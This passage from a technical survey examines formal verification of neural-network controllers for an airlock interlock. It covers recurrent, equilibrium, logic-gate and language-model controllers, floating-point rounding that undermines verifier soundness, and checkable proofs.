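They can also work in the other direction, starting from every conceivable state and applying steps until all the remaining states satisfy the property. If the engineer initially assumes only that h is at most 10, six steps reduce this limit to 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and finally 2.125. That is below 2.2, so the property holds from then on, and a bounded check covers the earlier steps.

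With these searches, Hosseini and colleagues proved that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. The proofs for four different angle limits took between 5 and 12 seconds each. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, the tool proved the tightest angle limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser ones, even though proving the tightest limit also proves those. All these proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's movement.

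They also proved that, for systems of this kind, no algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit. Properties with a time limit are decidable, though the time needed to decide them can grow very quickly.

A newer method, from Zhang and Xu's *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), computes the reachable states exactly for a chosen number of steps. It represents them as a hybrid zonotope, a geometric set that uses yes-or-no variables for the ReLU cases. An engineer can limit the number of these variables, but the resulting set is larger. The method can also work backwards from an unsafe state to the starting states that lead there. It models the plant with a second recurrent network, so a proof about an airlock would depend on how closely that network matched the real doors.

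In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue that exact worst-case verification is poorly suited to recurrent controllers. Simple limits on the hidden state admit combinations of values that no real history produces, and these cause false alarms. Measuring exactly how much of the hidden-state space leads to a violation is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. Their method instead samples hidden states and estimates the share that leads to a violation, with a stated error and confidence level.

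Such an estimate is useful for comparing two controllers, but it cannot replace an interlock proof, which must show that the share is zero. An estimate with an error of 0.1 per cent cannot distinguish zero from one in two thousand. The hardness result does not rule out a proof, because a proof does not need the exact set of hidden states. In the waiting example, the proof can use the range [0, 2] even though h never quite reaches 2.

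### Networks that iterate until they settle

An equilibrium network repeats one calculation until its values stop changing, and the number of repetitions can differ from one input to the next. With ReLU units and input x, the final values z satisfy

z = max(0, Wz + Ux + c)

where W and U hold the weights and c the constants. A verifier can ignore the repetitions and search for a solution of this equation that breaks the property. Each ReLU still has two linear cases, so the methods for feedforward networks carry over, with z now on both sides.

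Suppose two units hold each other back:

zA = max(0, a − 0.5zB)

zB = max(0, b − 0.5zA)

A door opens if its score is above 2/3. If both scores were above 2/3, the first equation would give zA + 0.5zB = a, and the left side would exceed 1. But a is at most 1, so no solution opens both doors.

This proof is useful only if a solution exists. The equation z = max(0, 2z + 1) has no solution, so a verifier can prove any claim about its solutions, but repeating the calculation from z = 0 produces 1, 3, 7 and ever larger values.

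There should also be only one solution. If the weight 0.5 in the two-unit network is replaced by 2, the requests a = b = 1 have three solutions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). A verifier has to consider all three, including any that the controller never reaches. If both scores start at zero and update together, they alternate between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and never reach a solution.

Monotone equilibrium networks avoid both problems by restricting the weights. For every nonzero list of numbers d, the product d·Wd must be less than d·d. This guarantees exactly one solution for each input. To see why there can't be more than one, let d be the difference between two solutions for the same input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values or reverses their order, so d·d ≤ d·Wd. The restriction allows this only if d is zero, so the two solutions are the same. The two-unit network satisfies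 the restriction with a weight of 0.5 but not with a weight of 2. Existing certificates for these networks mostly cover image classifiers and small changes to one image, a much narrower claim than an interlock needs.

A controller also has to stop at some point, and the proof about the solution does not cover the values it has reached by then. With a = b = 1 and a weight of 0.5, both scores settle at 2/3. If they start at zero and update together, they pass through 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 first. A controller that stops after any odd number of repetitions orders both doors to open.

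An engineer can correct for this by bounding the remaining error and raising the threshold accordingly. In this network, each repetition at least halves the larger of the two errors, which is at most 1 at the start. After ten repetitions it is below 0.001, so a threshold of 0.668 is safe. If the controller always stops after ten repetitions, the engineer can also unroll them into a ten-layer network and verify that network directly.

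The error bound has to come from the procedure the controller actually runs. For example, the equation z = max(0, 1 − 2z) meets the monotone condition and has the single solution 1/3, but repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from zero, alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Averaging each new value with the old one makes the iteration converge.

### Units that update in any order

So far the two scores have updated at the same time. In some systems, each part updates whenever it is ready, so a proof has to cover every possible update schedule.

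This is easy when the condition gives each unit its own allowed range, so that the ranges together form a box. If any unit that updates from a state in the box gets a new value within its range, the state stays in the box under every schedule. When several units update together, each computes its new value from a state in the box and stays within its range, while the others keep values that were already allowed. Out-of-date readings are also safe, because any mixture of old and new values is in the box. For n units, n checks therefore cover every order, every simultaneous update and every delay.

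In the two-unit network with a weight of 0.5, the range from 0 to 1 works for both scores. Neither can exceed 1, because each score is a request, which is at most 1, minus a quantity that is never negative.

The condition "not both scores above 2/3" is not a box, because it allows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any box containing those two states also contains (1, 1). The table shows what happens with a = b = 1. In the last two columns, A updates first and B then uses A's new score.

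| Round | Together: zA | Together: zB | In turn: zA | In turn: zB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.688 | 0.656 |

Updating the units one at a time preserves the rule. If B's score is above 2/3, A's new score is below 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the same holds with the doors swapped. The controller can therefore stop after any update without ordering both doors open. Updating the units simultaneously breaks the rule in the first round, for the same reason that simultaneous evaluation broke the two-rung ladder program.

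An engineer has to check a rule like this for every set of units that may update together. Two units have three such sets, and ten units have 1,023. A solver can cover them all in one query if each unit gets a yes-or-no variable that selects its old or new value. If units may also read out-of-date values, the query has to include those values.

A different design makes the rule independent of the schedule. The network stores its choice as a single number d, and ordinary code opens A if d is above 0.1 and B if d is below −0.1. No value of d opens both doors, however the network computed it. Both comparisons must use the same copy of d, or the code could open A based on an old value and B based on a new one.

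### Language models

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. In a transformer, the usual design, each token takes one pass through a fixed series of layers. The software adds the new token to the input and runs the model again until the model produces an end marker, so the number of passes depends on what the model writes. The model's memory is the text so far. Because this text grows with every pass, a fixed set of ranges cannot describe it, although such a set can describe the hidden state of a recurrent network. If the model can call other programs, it also has to wait for their answers.

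This affects the door property as well as the running time. The sensor reading in the prompt gets older while the model writes, so if an answer takes 20 seconds, the controller acts on a reading that is 20 seconds old. The proof for late sensors in the previous section relied on a known delay and a record of the commands given during it.

Most systems also choose tokens at random, using probabilities that the model computes. An interlock has to hold for every text that has any chance of appearing. If a dangerous command has a one-in-a-million chance at each decision, a controller that decides once per second would give that command about once every 12 days on average.

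Ordinary code can enforce the command property without any analysis of the model. It stops the model's text generation after a fixed number of tokens, accepts only "open A", "open B" or "open neither" as the answer, and treats anything else as "open neither". As with the argmax output layer, no answer can then open both doors in one step. This guarantee no longer holds if the model can send a separate order to each door in the same step.

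Whether B stays shut until A's sensor reads "closed" still depends on the weights, and formal results for transformers fall far short of what an interlock needs. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition left more than a third of the queries about small image transformers unsettled, and a language model with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times larger than any of those networks. A proof about a language model would also have to cover many passes and every text the model might receive or write, not just small changes to one image.

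A transformer's attention layers make verification harder. These layers, which determine how much each token influences the others, multiply computed values together and apply exponential functions, so they are not piecewise linear. Splitting every ReLU into two cases therefore does not reduce the network to linear problems. A verifier has to bound the attention operations above and below with simpler functions, and the resulting errors can grow from layer to layer and from token to token.

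Results for recurrent networks may transfer more easily to language models that have a hidden state of fixed size. Hosseini and colleagues' definitions cover one such family, state-space models, which includes Mamba. But their experiments used only small recurrent networks.

A language model with a limited text length and a deterministic choice of tokens can be checked exhaustively in principle, but there are far too many possible texts to do so in practice. With 50,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ full-length texts, compared with about 10¹⁵ states in the Princess Marijke model.

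An engineer can check every possible prompt if the prompt is a fixed form with only a few blanks. Two door sensors and two request buttons have 16 combinations, so the engineer can run the model on all 16 prompts and inspect the answers. Adding a pressure reading with 1,000 possible values makes 16,000 prompts, which would take about 44 hours at ten seconds each. The result is a proof if the model keeps nothing between decisions and the computer running it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But the complete list of answers could then replace the model, and the form leaves no room for the free-text instructions that might have justified using a language model.

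Fink and colleagues wrote in 2025 that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, did not consider any kind of neural network for safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong.

### A learned model in place of the computer

*Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the computer itself with a learned model. A hidden "runtime state" serves as program, memory, and input and output. At each step, the model updates this state from the current screen and the user's action, then samples the next screen from a probability distribution. An interlock running on such a machine would have no separate program for a model checker to read. An invariant would have to be a set of runtime states that no update can leave, whatever action the user takes and whatever screen the model samples.

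The prototypes are video models that imitate a text terminal and a graphical desktop. Zhuge and colleagues trained the terminal model on clips of about five seconds. They report that it can keep text readable and follow short sequences of commands, but that exact symbolic work remains the main bottleneck. Its score on one set of symbolic tests rose from 4 to 83 per cent when they changed only the prompts, but about one answer in six was still wrong. The tests also used recorded actions, so they did not show what happens when the model's output affects its next input, as it would in an airlock.

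Zhuge and colleagues' long-term aim is to build a machine whose behaviour stays consistent unless someone explicitly reprograms it. An interlock proof would have to assume this consistency, because an invariant proved for one update rule need not hold for another. They list stable symbolic processing and controlled updates among the unsolved problems.

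## Whether the proof holds on the machine that runs the network

Most of the proofs so far treat the network's numbers as exact. A real computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds nearly every result. The deployed network, as computed on a particular machine, can therefore produce slightly different scores from the network in the proof. Suppose a proof shows that door B's score never rises above zero while door A is open. A score of exactly zero in the proof may come out as 0.0000001 on the machine, which would open door B.

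### The same sum in two orders

Most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only every second one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of a sum matters:

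2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first line, the machine cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so it rounds the result down to 2⁵³ and the 1 disappears. The second line needs no rounding. The example assumes the machine always rounds down, but the usual rule of rounding to the nearest number gives the same two answers.

As explained in the section on PLCs, parallel hardware such as a graphics processor (GPU) may add up a unit's products in a different order on each run. A single processor core often adds them from left to right. The software library and the number of inputs in a batch also affect the order.

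For their tests, Szász and colleagues built five networks that behave well in exact arithmetic and badly on particular machines. Three of the networks depend on the order of arithmetic operations, and the researchers ran these with two software libraries, on an ordinary processor and on a GPU, in batches of 1 and 10 images. For one network, changing only the batch size switched its accuracy between 98 per cent and 0.1 per cent on three of the four combinations of library and hardware.

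### The deployed network as a set of outputs

Szász and colleagues write f(x) for the network's output in exact arithmetic. They write E for the environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. The deployed network r(x, E) is then the set of all outputs that have any chance of occurring for input x. If the environment always uses the same order, the set has one member. For the airlock, the command property becomes:

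for every allowed input x that the machine can represent, no output in r(x, E) orders both doors open

An output that occurs once in a billion runs still belongs to the set, so one bad order is enough to break the property.

A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it proves holds for f, and practically sound if every property it proves holds for r. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even if the verifier runs in exact arithmetic, because it still analyses f rather than r.

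A verifier's interval can exclude the machine's result if the two add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose the numbers are 1, 1 and 2⁵³. A verifier that uses intervals and adds the two 1s first gets 2 and then 2⁵³ + 2, both exactly, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2⁵³, which lies outside the interval.

If the verifier does its arithmetic in the same order as the machine and rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, its interval always contains the machine's result. If the order is unknown, the verifier needs the orders that produce the smallest and largest results. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the smallest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard.

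They then tested eight verifiers on their networks, using 100 images. "Caught" means that the verifier never certified the bad network.

| Verifiers | Other precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, the competition winner. The successes on the medium network were partly luck, because some tools use wider intervals than others and these happened to include the bad output. The hard network is weaker evidence about real machines. It behaved normally in all eight environments, so the failures show that a bad order exists, but not that any common machine uses it.

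Szász and colleagues conclude that they know of no method that is sound in stochastic environments, where the order can change between runs.

### A margin larger than the rounding error

An engineer does not have to find the worst order if one error bound covers every order. Consider a unit that computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Each rounding multiplies a result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the unit roundoff, half the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. Each product goes through one rounding when the machine computes it and at most n − 1 more as the machine adds it to the others. This is true for every order, so

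|computed − exact| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|

If n·u is well below 1, the right-hand side is roughly n·u·Σ|wᵢxᵢ|. The formula leaves out a tiny extra error for numbers very close to zero, and it requires that no number grows too large for the format. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, it gives:

| Format | Unit roundoff u | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | about 0.00000000001 |
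| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | about 0.006 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | about 63 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | about 4,800 |

The two-door network from the section on input-output proofs always keeps at least one output at −0.1 or below, so an error of 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic cannot lift that output above zero. If the machine both multiplies and adds in bfloat16, n·u is about 3.9 and the bound is useless. Some accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the error of the sum much smaller.

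The bound also covers sums for which a verifier's range can be wrong. The exact sum of nine 1s and 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 9. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time rounds each of them away, an error of 9. The sum takes nine additions and no multiplications, so the bound is just over 9. A zonotope verifier's range can leave out the machine's result even if the verifier widens the range at every addition. If it adds the 1s first, it allows for only one rounding of a number near 2⁵³, while the machine may round such a number nine times.

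*Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives a smaller error bound that holds with a chosen probability if the rounding errors are independent and average zero. An interlock cannot rely on this bound, because the rounding errors are the same every time for a fixed input and summation order. If those errors cause an input to open both doors once, that input will open them on every run.

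### Carrying the error through the layers

The error in one layer's output enters the next layer, which may enlarge it. Let D be the largest error so far. After the next layer it is at most

α·D + β

where α is the most that the layer can stretch a change in its input, with a small allowance for rounding, and β is the layer's own rounding error. The ReLU adds nothing, because max(0, x) needs no rounding and never increases the difference between two numbers.

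Suppose each layer can double an error and adds 0.001 of its own. The total is 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two and 0.007 after three. It reaches 0.063 after six layers and 0.127 after seven, so a margin of 0.1 covers six layers but not seven.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) turns this calculation into a certifier for networks that classify inputs. The certifier tries to show that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. It calculates how much such a change could reduce the winning score's lead in exact arithmetic, then subtracts the rounding error from the remaining lead. It also checks layer by layer that no number can overflow.

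Murray tested six networks in 32-bit arithmetic. On five of them, accounting for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, which classifies small colour photographs, the share fell from 46 to 19 per cent. Measuring the actual rounding error against a 64-bit run raised it to 33 per cent. No inputs could be certified in float16.

An interlock has to hold over the whole operating range. Murray's error bound depends only on the overall size of the inputs, so an engineer could calculate one bound, e, for the largest allowed input. An ordinary verifier would then have to prove that, for every allowed input, at least one door's exact output is −e or lower. If it succeeds, rounding cannot make both outputs positive. Nobody seems to have tried this on an airlock, but it only combines two existing calculations.

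The classical error bound holds for any order of operations, which weakens the claim that no known method is sound when the order varies. Murray shows that the bound can still give useful answers for networks with up to twelve hidden layers. However, it assumes that the machine computes ordinary products and sums and rounds each operation in the standard way. Some libraries use Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm that computes different intermediate results, so the bound does not apply to it. Murray leaves fused operations and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

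*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) claims that its verifier, GPUPoly, also covers every order because it widens the terms of every sum to allow for rounding. Murray accepts the claim, but found that GPUPoly's 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of five networks. The claim is doubtful because Szász and colleagues proved that a widening method from the same source can miss possible results when the order is unknown, though they did not test GPUPoly itself.

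### Whole numbers instead of floating point

Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the machine has room for every intermediate result. Fixed-point numbers are whole numbers with an agreed scale, so a machine might store 1.25 as 125 hundredths. Multiplying them can still require rounding, but the error never exceeds a known fixed amount.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images for which the verifier MIPVerify guaranteed a network's answer, but the network gave a different answer when it ran in PyTorch, a common software library. They suggest networks with whole-number arithmetic as one solution. Szász and colleagues also name fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make verification sound in practice. The Boolean circuits in the next section avoid the problem because they have no rounding.

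The main danger with whole numbers is overflow. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) explains that it also affects ordinary PLC programs. Some cheap PLC boards store whole numbers in 16 bits, which hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. If a program on such a board multiplies a pressure reading of 328 by 100, the exact answer is 32,800, but the board gets −32,736. A test for high pressure would then not trigger. A proof that assumes whole numbers of unlimited size would miss this error.

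The check also needs realistic limits on the inputs. Dantas and colleagues checked 123 PLC programs for 16-bit overflow and got alarms for 54, all of them false because the checker had tried sensor values that the hardware cannot produce. For example, a 10-bit converter returns only readings from 0 to 1,023. Once the checker used the real ranges, it found no overflows in the 123 programs, but it still found them in programs written to overflow.

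### Checking the code and fixing the order

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, with every number represented by its actual bits. This can reveal faults that do not exist in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of a ReLU. SoftSign always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that a more urgent request never lowers a door's score could therefore fail on the machine.

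The file that describes a network is not enough for this kind of check, because ONNX, the usual exchange format, does not fix the order of the operations. Manino and colleagues therefore translated networks into C code, which does fix the order. For two of the properties that earlier tools had refuted, none of the known counterexamples worked on the translated network.

Eight general-purpose software verifiers were tested on 912 tasks, ranging from single functions to neural networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. This is consistent with the slow checks of the PLC code for CERN's cooling-tower network.

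If the machine always does its additions in one known order, the verifier can use a check that needs less computation. It calculates intervals in that order, with the machine's number format and rounding rules, and rounds the bounds outwards. Szász and colleagues prove that these intervals contain the machine's output. A PLC that runs the additions one after another may already have a known, fixed order. On a GPU, an engineer would need kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) that keep to a fixed order, and these would probably run somewhat slower. A new library version or a different batch size may change the order, in which case the engineer has to repeat the check.

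### Rounding in the closed loop

A rounding error can also undermine a proof about the doors' movement. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE, the method that compares a network with a proved control envelope, to cover errors in sensing, calculation and movement.

They begin with a robot much like the car in the earlier VerSAILLE example, except that it can only move towards a wall. With p as its distance from the wall and T again as the longest time between decisions, the envelope permits any speed v of zero or more for which

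p − Tv ≥ 0

In exact arithmetic, the robot never hits the wall. But when p is zero, the only permitted speed is zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not solve this, because further small errors can still push the robot into the wall. No network whose speed may be slightly too high can be safe under this envelope.

The problem disappears if the robot can reverse. If δ is the largest possible error, the robot chooses v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. Teuber and colleagues call an envelope robust if it contains a command in every state that stays safe whatever the error. They describe this as a game in which a "Demon" chooses the command and an "Angel" chooses the worst error, which explains their title. For a network f, the query becomes

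if p ≥ 0 and |ε| ≤ δ, then p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0

A proof that the controller stays safe despite any error up to δ holds for all time, as with VerSAILLE. The tool Daisy then writes fixed-point code whose rounding error stays below δ. Teuber and colleagues proved that a simple formula controlling the robot is safe for speed errors of up to 0.25. This allowed Daisy to use at most 17 bits per number instead of 32, and the estimated running time fell from 68 to 30 clock cycles.

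Verifying a fixed-point network directly is PSPACE-hard, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem and probably harder. Adding an error allowance to the exact query avoids this. Two collision-avoidance networks that VerSAILLE had proved safe also passed with the allowance, in 27 and 19 minutes, compared with 19 and 16 without it. Daisy then needed almost two hours for each network.

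The method also exposed a weakness in an earlier proof about a car following another. The proof's envelope relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so the guarantee failed if the car braked slightly less hard. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the envelope before they could verify the network.

Door commands are either on or off, so a tiny error can change a command when a score is close to the threshold. This is harmless if both commands are safe, as when rounding may decide whether door A opens now or one step later. But rounding must not lift door B's score above zero while A is open, so the three queries in the door proof need a margin too.

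### Errors in the verifier

The verifier's own calculations are another source of error. Murray writes that α,β-CROWN, nnenum and several other leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic both in their own computation and in the network's. Jia and Rinard note that other researchers had already seen two older verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, return wrong results on large benchmarks.

Rounding every bound outwards prevents some of these errors. In GPUPoly, this doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations. Outward rounding does not protect against ordinary programming mistakes. Proving the whole verifier correct would, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool.

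The more practical safeguard is a proof that a small separate program can check. Marabou, the verifier from the spacecraft docking study, can produce such a proof in the form of a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two cases, and each leaf lists multipliers that turn the remaining conditions into a contradiction.

The earlier proof for the two-door network has this form. The network's two outputs, each multiplied by 1, add up to −0.2, so they cannot both be positive. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear conditions like these contradict each other. Finding them in a large network can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker also has to confirm that the tree covers both cases of every split.

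*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) tests this approach on four queries for each of 45 networks. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins, so a mistake there would go unnoticed.

The checker built into Marabou also uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so a rounding error could make it accept a false proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds formal proofs about the checker itself, including theorems that justify its test for contradictions.

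Such a checker can confirm that the exact outputs keep the required margin, but not that the margin is large enough for the deployed network, so the error bound needs its own proof. Murray proved the theory behind the bound in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step, but only for one order of addition. The claim for all other orders rests on a standard textbook result. The certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has proved correct. Murray used AI tools to help develop both the proof and the certifier. Rocq checks the proof however it was written, but the evidence for the certifier comes from audits and from tests in which its exact-arithmetic part reproduced the results of an earlier, formally verified certifier.

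## Training a controller that is itself a checkable circuit

A circuit of logic gates avoids the rounding errors described in the previous section, because every signal in it is exactly 0 or 1, and it has no ReLUs to split. If training produced such a circuit instead of an ordinary network, an engineer could check it much as ESBMC-PLC checks a ladder diagram. Training one is difficult because gradient descent, the usual method, improves a network through many small changes to its numbers, and no small change turns an OR gate into an AND gate.

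### Choosing gates by gradient descent

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) presents a way to train a logic gate network, which consists of layers of two-input gates. Each gate computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND, OR or "pass on the second input". The wiring is random and stays fixed, so training only chooses a function for each gate.

During training, signals can take any value between 0 and 1. AND becomes x·y and OR becomes x + y − x·y, which give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1. Each gate computes all 16 functions and outputs their weighted average. The weights sum to 1, and gradient descent can gradually shift them from one function to another.

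Suppose a gate should output 0 when "someone requests door A" is true and "door B is closed" is false. If AND has a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4, the gate outputs 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4. Training reduces this error by moving weight from OR to AND. When training ends, the software keeps only the function with the largest weight in each gate, which produces a fixed Boolean circuit.

This last step can change the controller's behaviour. If OR had ended with a weight of 0.55 and AND with 0.45, the trained gate would output 0.55 but the final gate would output 1. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) reports that the weights typically settle on one function and that the final step reduces accuracy very little. However, *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes that the standard method chooses each gate's function separately, without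 accounting for the effect on the task. For an interlock, this gap affects the controller's performance but not the proof's validity, as long as the verifier checks the final circuit.

### Two output bits and a SAT solver

The following circuit has one output bit for each door:

```
g1   := reqA and closedB
g2   := reqB and closedA
outA := g1
outB := g2 and not g1
```

A SAT solver determines whether any true-or-false values satisfy a list of clauses. Each gate translates into a few clauses. For the last gate they are:

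- not outB, or g2
- not outB, or not g1
- outB, or not g2, or g1

To check the command property, the engineer adds the violation, "outA and outB". Since outA is true, g1 is true. The second clause then makes outB false, which contradicts the violation, so no input opens both doors.

Suppose training had chosen "pass on g2" for the last gate. This differs from the correct function only when g1 and g2 are both true, which may be rare in training. The solver would return the counterexample in which both doors are closed and both have requests. A two-input gate needs at most four clauses, so a circuit with 900 gates needs at most 3,600 clauses.

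The three queries in the door proof work in the same way, and the door model from that proof carries over unchanged.

A position or pressure reading needs several bits. Thermometer encoding compares the reading with a list of thresholds and sets one bit for each threshold the reading has reached. With thresholds at 25, 50 and 75 per cent, a door that is 60 per cent open gives 1, 1, 0. Every reading from 50 to just below 75 per cent gives the same bits, so a proof over a finite number of bit patterns covers all possible readings. The engineer has to exclude impossible patterns such as 0, 1, 0, or the solver may return counterexamples that no reading could produce.

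A circuit can also change its output abruptly at a threshold, unlike the continuous ReLU networks in the door proof.

A circuit can also store bits from one step to the next, like the coils in a ladder program. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) trains networks with this kind of memory. Checking such a network requires induction or a search of its reachable states, but there are finitely many states.

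The general problem is still NP-complete. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) names multipliers as one of the hardest kinds of circuit to verify, so replacing a network's arithmetic with gates doesn't make verification easy if the gates still perform much the same arithmetic. The hope is that training finds a small circuit that can act as the controller without that arithmetic.

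### Verification times for trained circuits

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained circuits on five datasets about people, such as census and credit records. Each circuit had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and sorted people into two, three or five classes. Each class had its own block of output bits, and the circuit chose the class whose block had the most 1s.

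The main property was fairness. The solver looked for two people who differed only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, but whom the circuit classified differently, with confidence above a given level about one of them. Confidence here means the winning class's share of all the output 1s. A binary search then found roughly the lowest confidence level at which no such pair existed. This query needs two copies of the circuit, whereas the command property needs one.

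For one of the largest circuits, with 300 gates per layer, and one of the smallest, with 50, every fairness query took less than 10 seconds. The full binary search, which had an eight-hour limit, timed out for nearly all circuits trained on the German Credit data with more than 100 gates per layer, but finished for every other circuit. The German Credit data have 16 features, while the other datasets have seven to nine, so a modest increase in inputs can make a small circuit too hard to check within the limit.

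On the census data, widening the last layer increased the solving time substantially, because the solver has to compare counts of more output bits. Adding gates to the earlier layers increased it only slightly. The wider last layer also raised accuracy from 82.6 to 83.4 per cent. An airlock controller with one output bit per door avoids the counting, so its queries should be easier to solve for a circuit of the same size, though nobody appears to have measured this.

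These results do not show how much faster circuits are to verify than ordinary networks. Kresse, Yu and colleagues could not reproduce the verification times in the most closely related study and left out a direct comparison. The circuits' accuracies were mostly similar to those of networks in earlier studies.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

A controller's errors can build up over thousands of steps, whereas sorting a record takes a single decision. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2026) trained circuits to control simulated robots. A Differentiable Weightless Controller (DWC) uses lookup tables in place of two-input gates. Each table reads six bits and stores an output bit for each of their 64 combinations, so it can represent any function of six bits. Training determines the contents of the tables and the connections between them.

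The standard version has three stages:

1. Thermometer encoding turns each sensor reading into 63 bits.
2. Two layers of about 1,024 lookup tables process the bits.
3. For each motor, the controller counts the 1s in one group of output bits, and a stored table converts the count into a command.

The lookup tables already work with exact bits during training, and only the gradient used to update them is approximate. Training therefore has no final step that replaces averaged gates with exact ones.

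Kresse and Lampert compared DWCs with ordinary networks and with networks whose weights have only two or three bits. The table shows the median reward over ten trained controllers, in thousands:

| Simulated robot | Ordinary network | 2- or 3-bit network | DWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 11.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Hopper | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
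| Walker2d | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The DWC matched the ordinary network on four robots, but on HalfCheetah it scored about a third lower and the robot ran more slowly. A much larger DWC, with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 bits per reading, scored more than 10,300. This suggests that the standard circuit was too small for the task, but a larger circuit is likely to be harder to verify. Results were less even with other training algorithms. With PPO, for example, the DWC did better than the ordinary network on Ant but clearly worse on Walker2d.

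The standard DWC takes two or three clock cycles, or 0.02 to 0.03 microseconds, per decision on a small FPGA, a chip with configurable lookup tables. This speed would make little difference to an airlock, because even a one-millisecond PLC scan is tens of thousands of times longer.

These rewards do not measure safety, and the study contains no safety proof. But an engineer could give a DWC the command property by design, as with the single stored number in the section on internal memory. The controller would produce one count for both doors, and its stored table would convert that count into one order. The engineer would still have to prove that an open door keeps the other shut.

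### Finding the decision that came too late to undo

When a proof fails, the engineer has to change the controller. Retraining may remove the fault but can introduce new ones elsewhere. Blocking the last command before the violation may not help, because the harmful decision can come earlier.

The doors at the end of the door proof, which start to move one step after an order even if the controller withdraws it, are an example:

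| Step | A's sensor | B's sensor | Order | Movement during the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | closed | open B | none |
| 1 | closed | closed | open A | B starts to open |
| 2 | closed | not closed | none | A starts to open while B is open |

At step 2, only door B is open, but the system is already in a losing state, meaning that every available choice eventually leads to an unsafe state. To prevent the violation, the controller had to choose differently at step 1.

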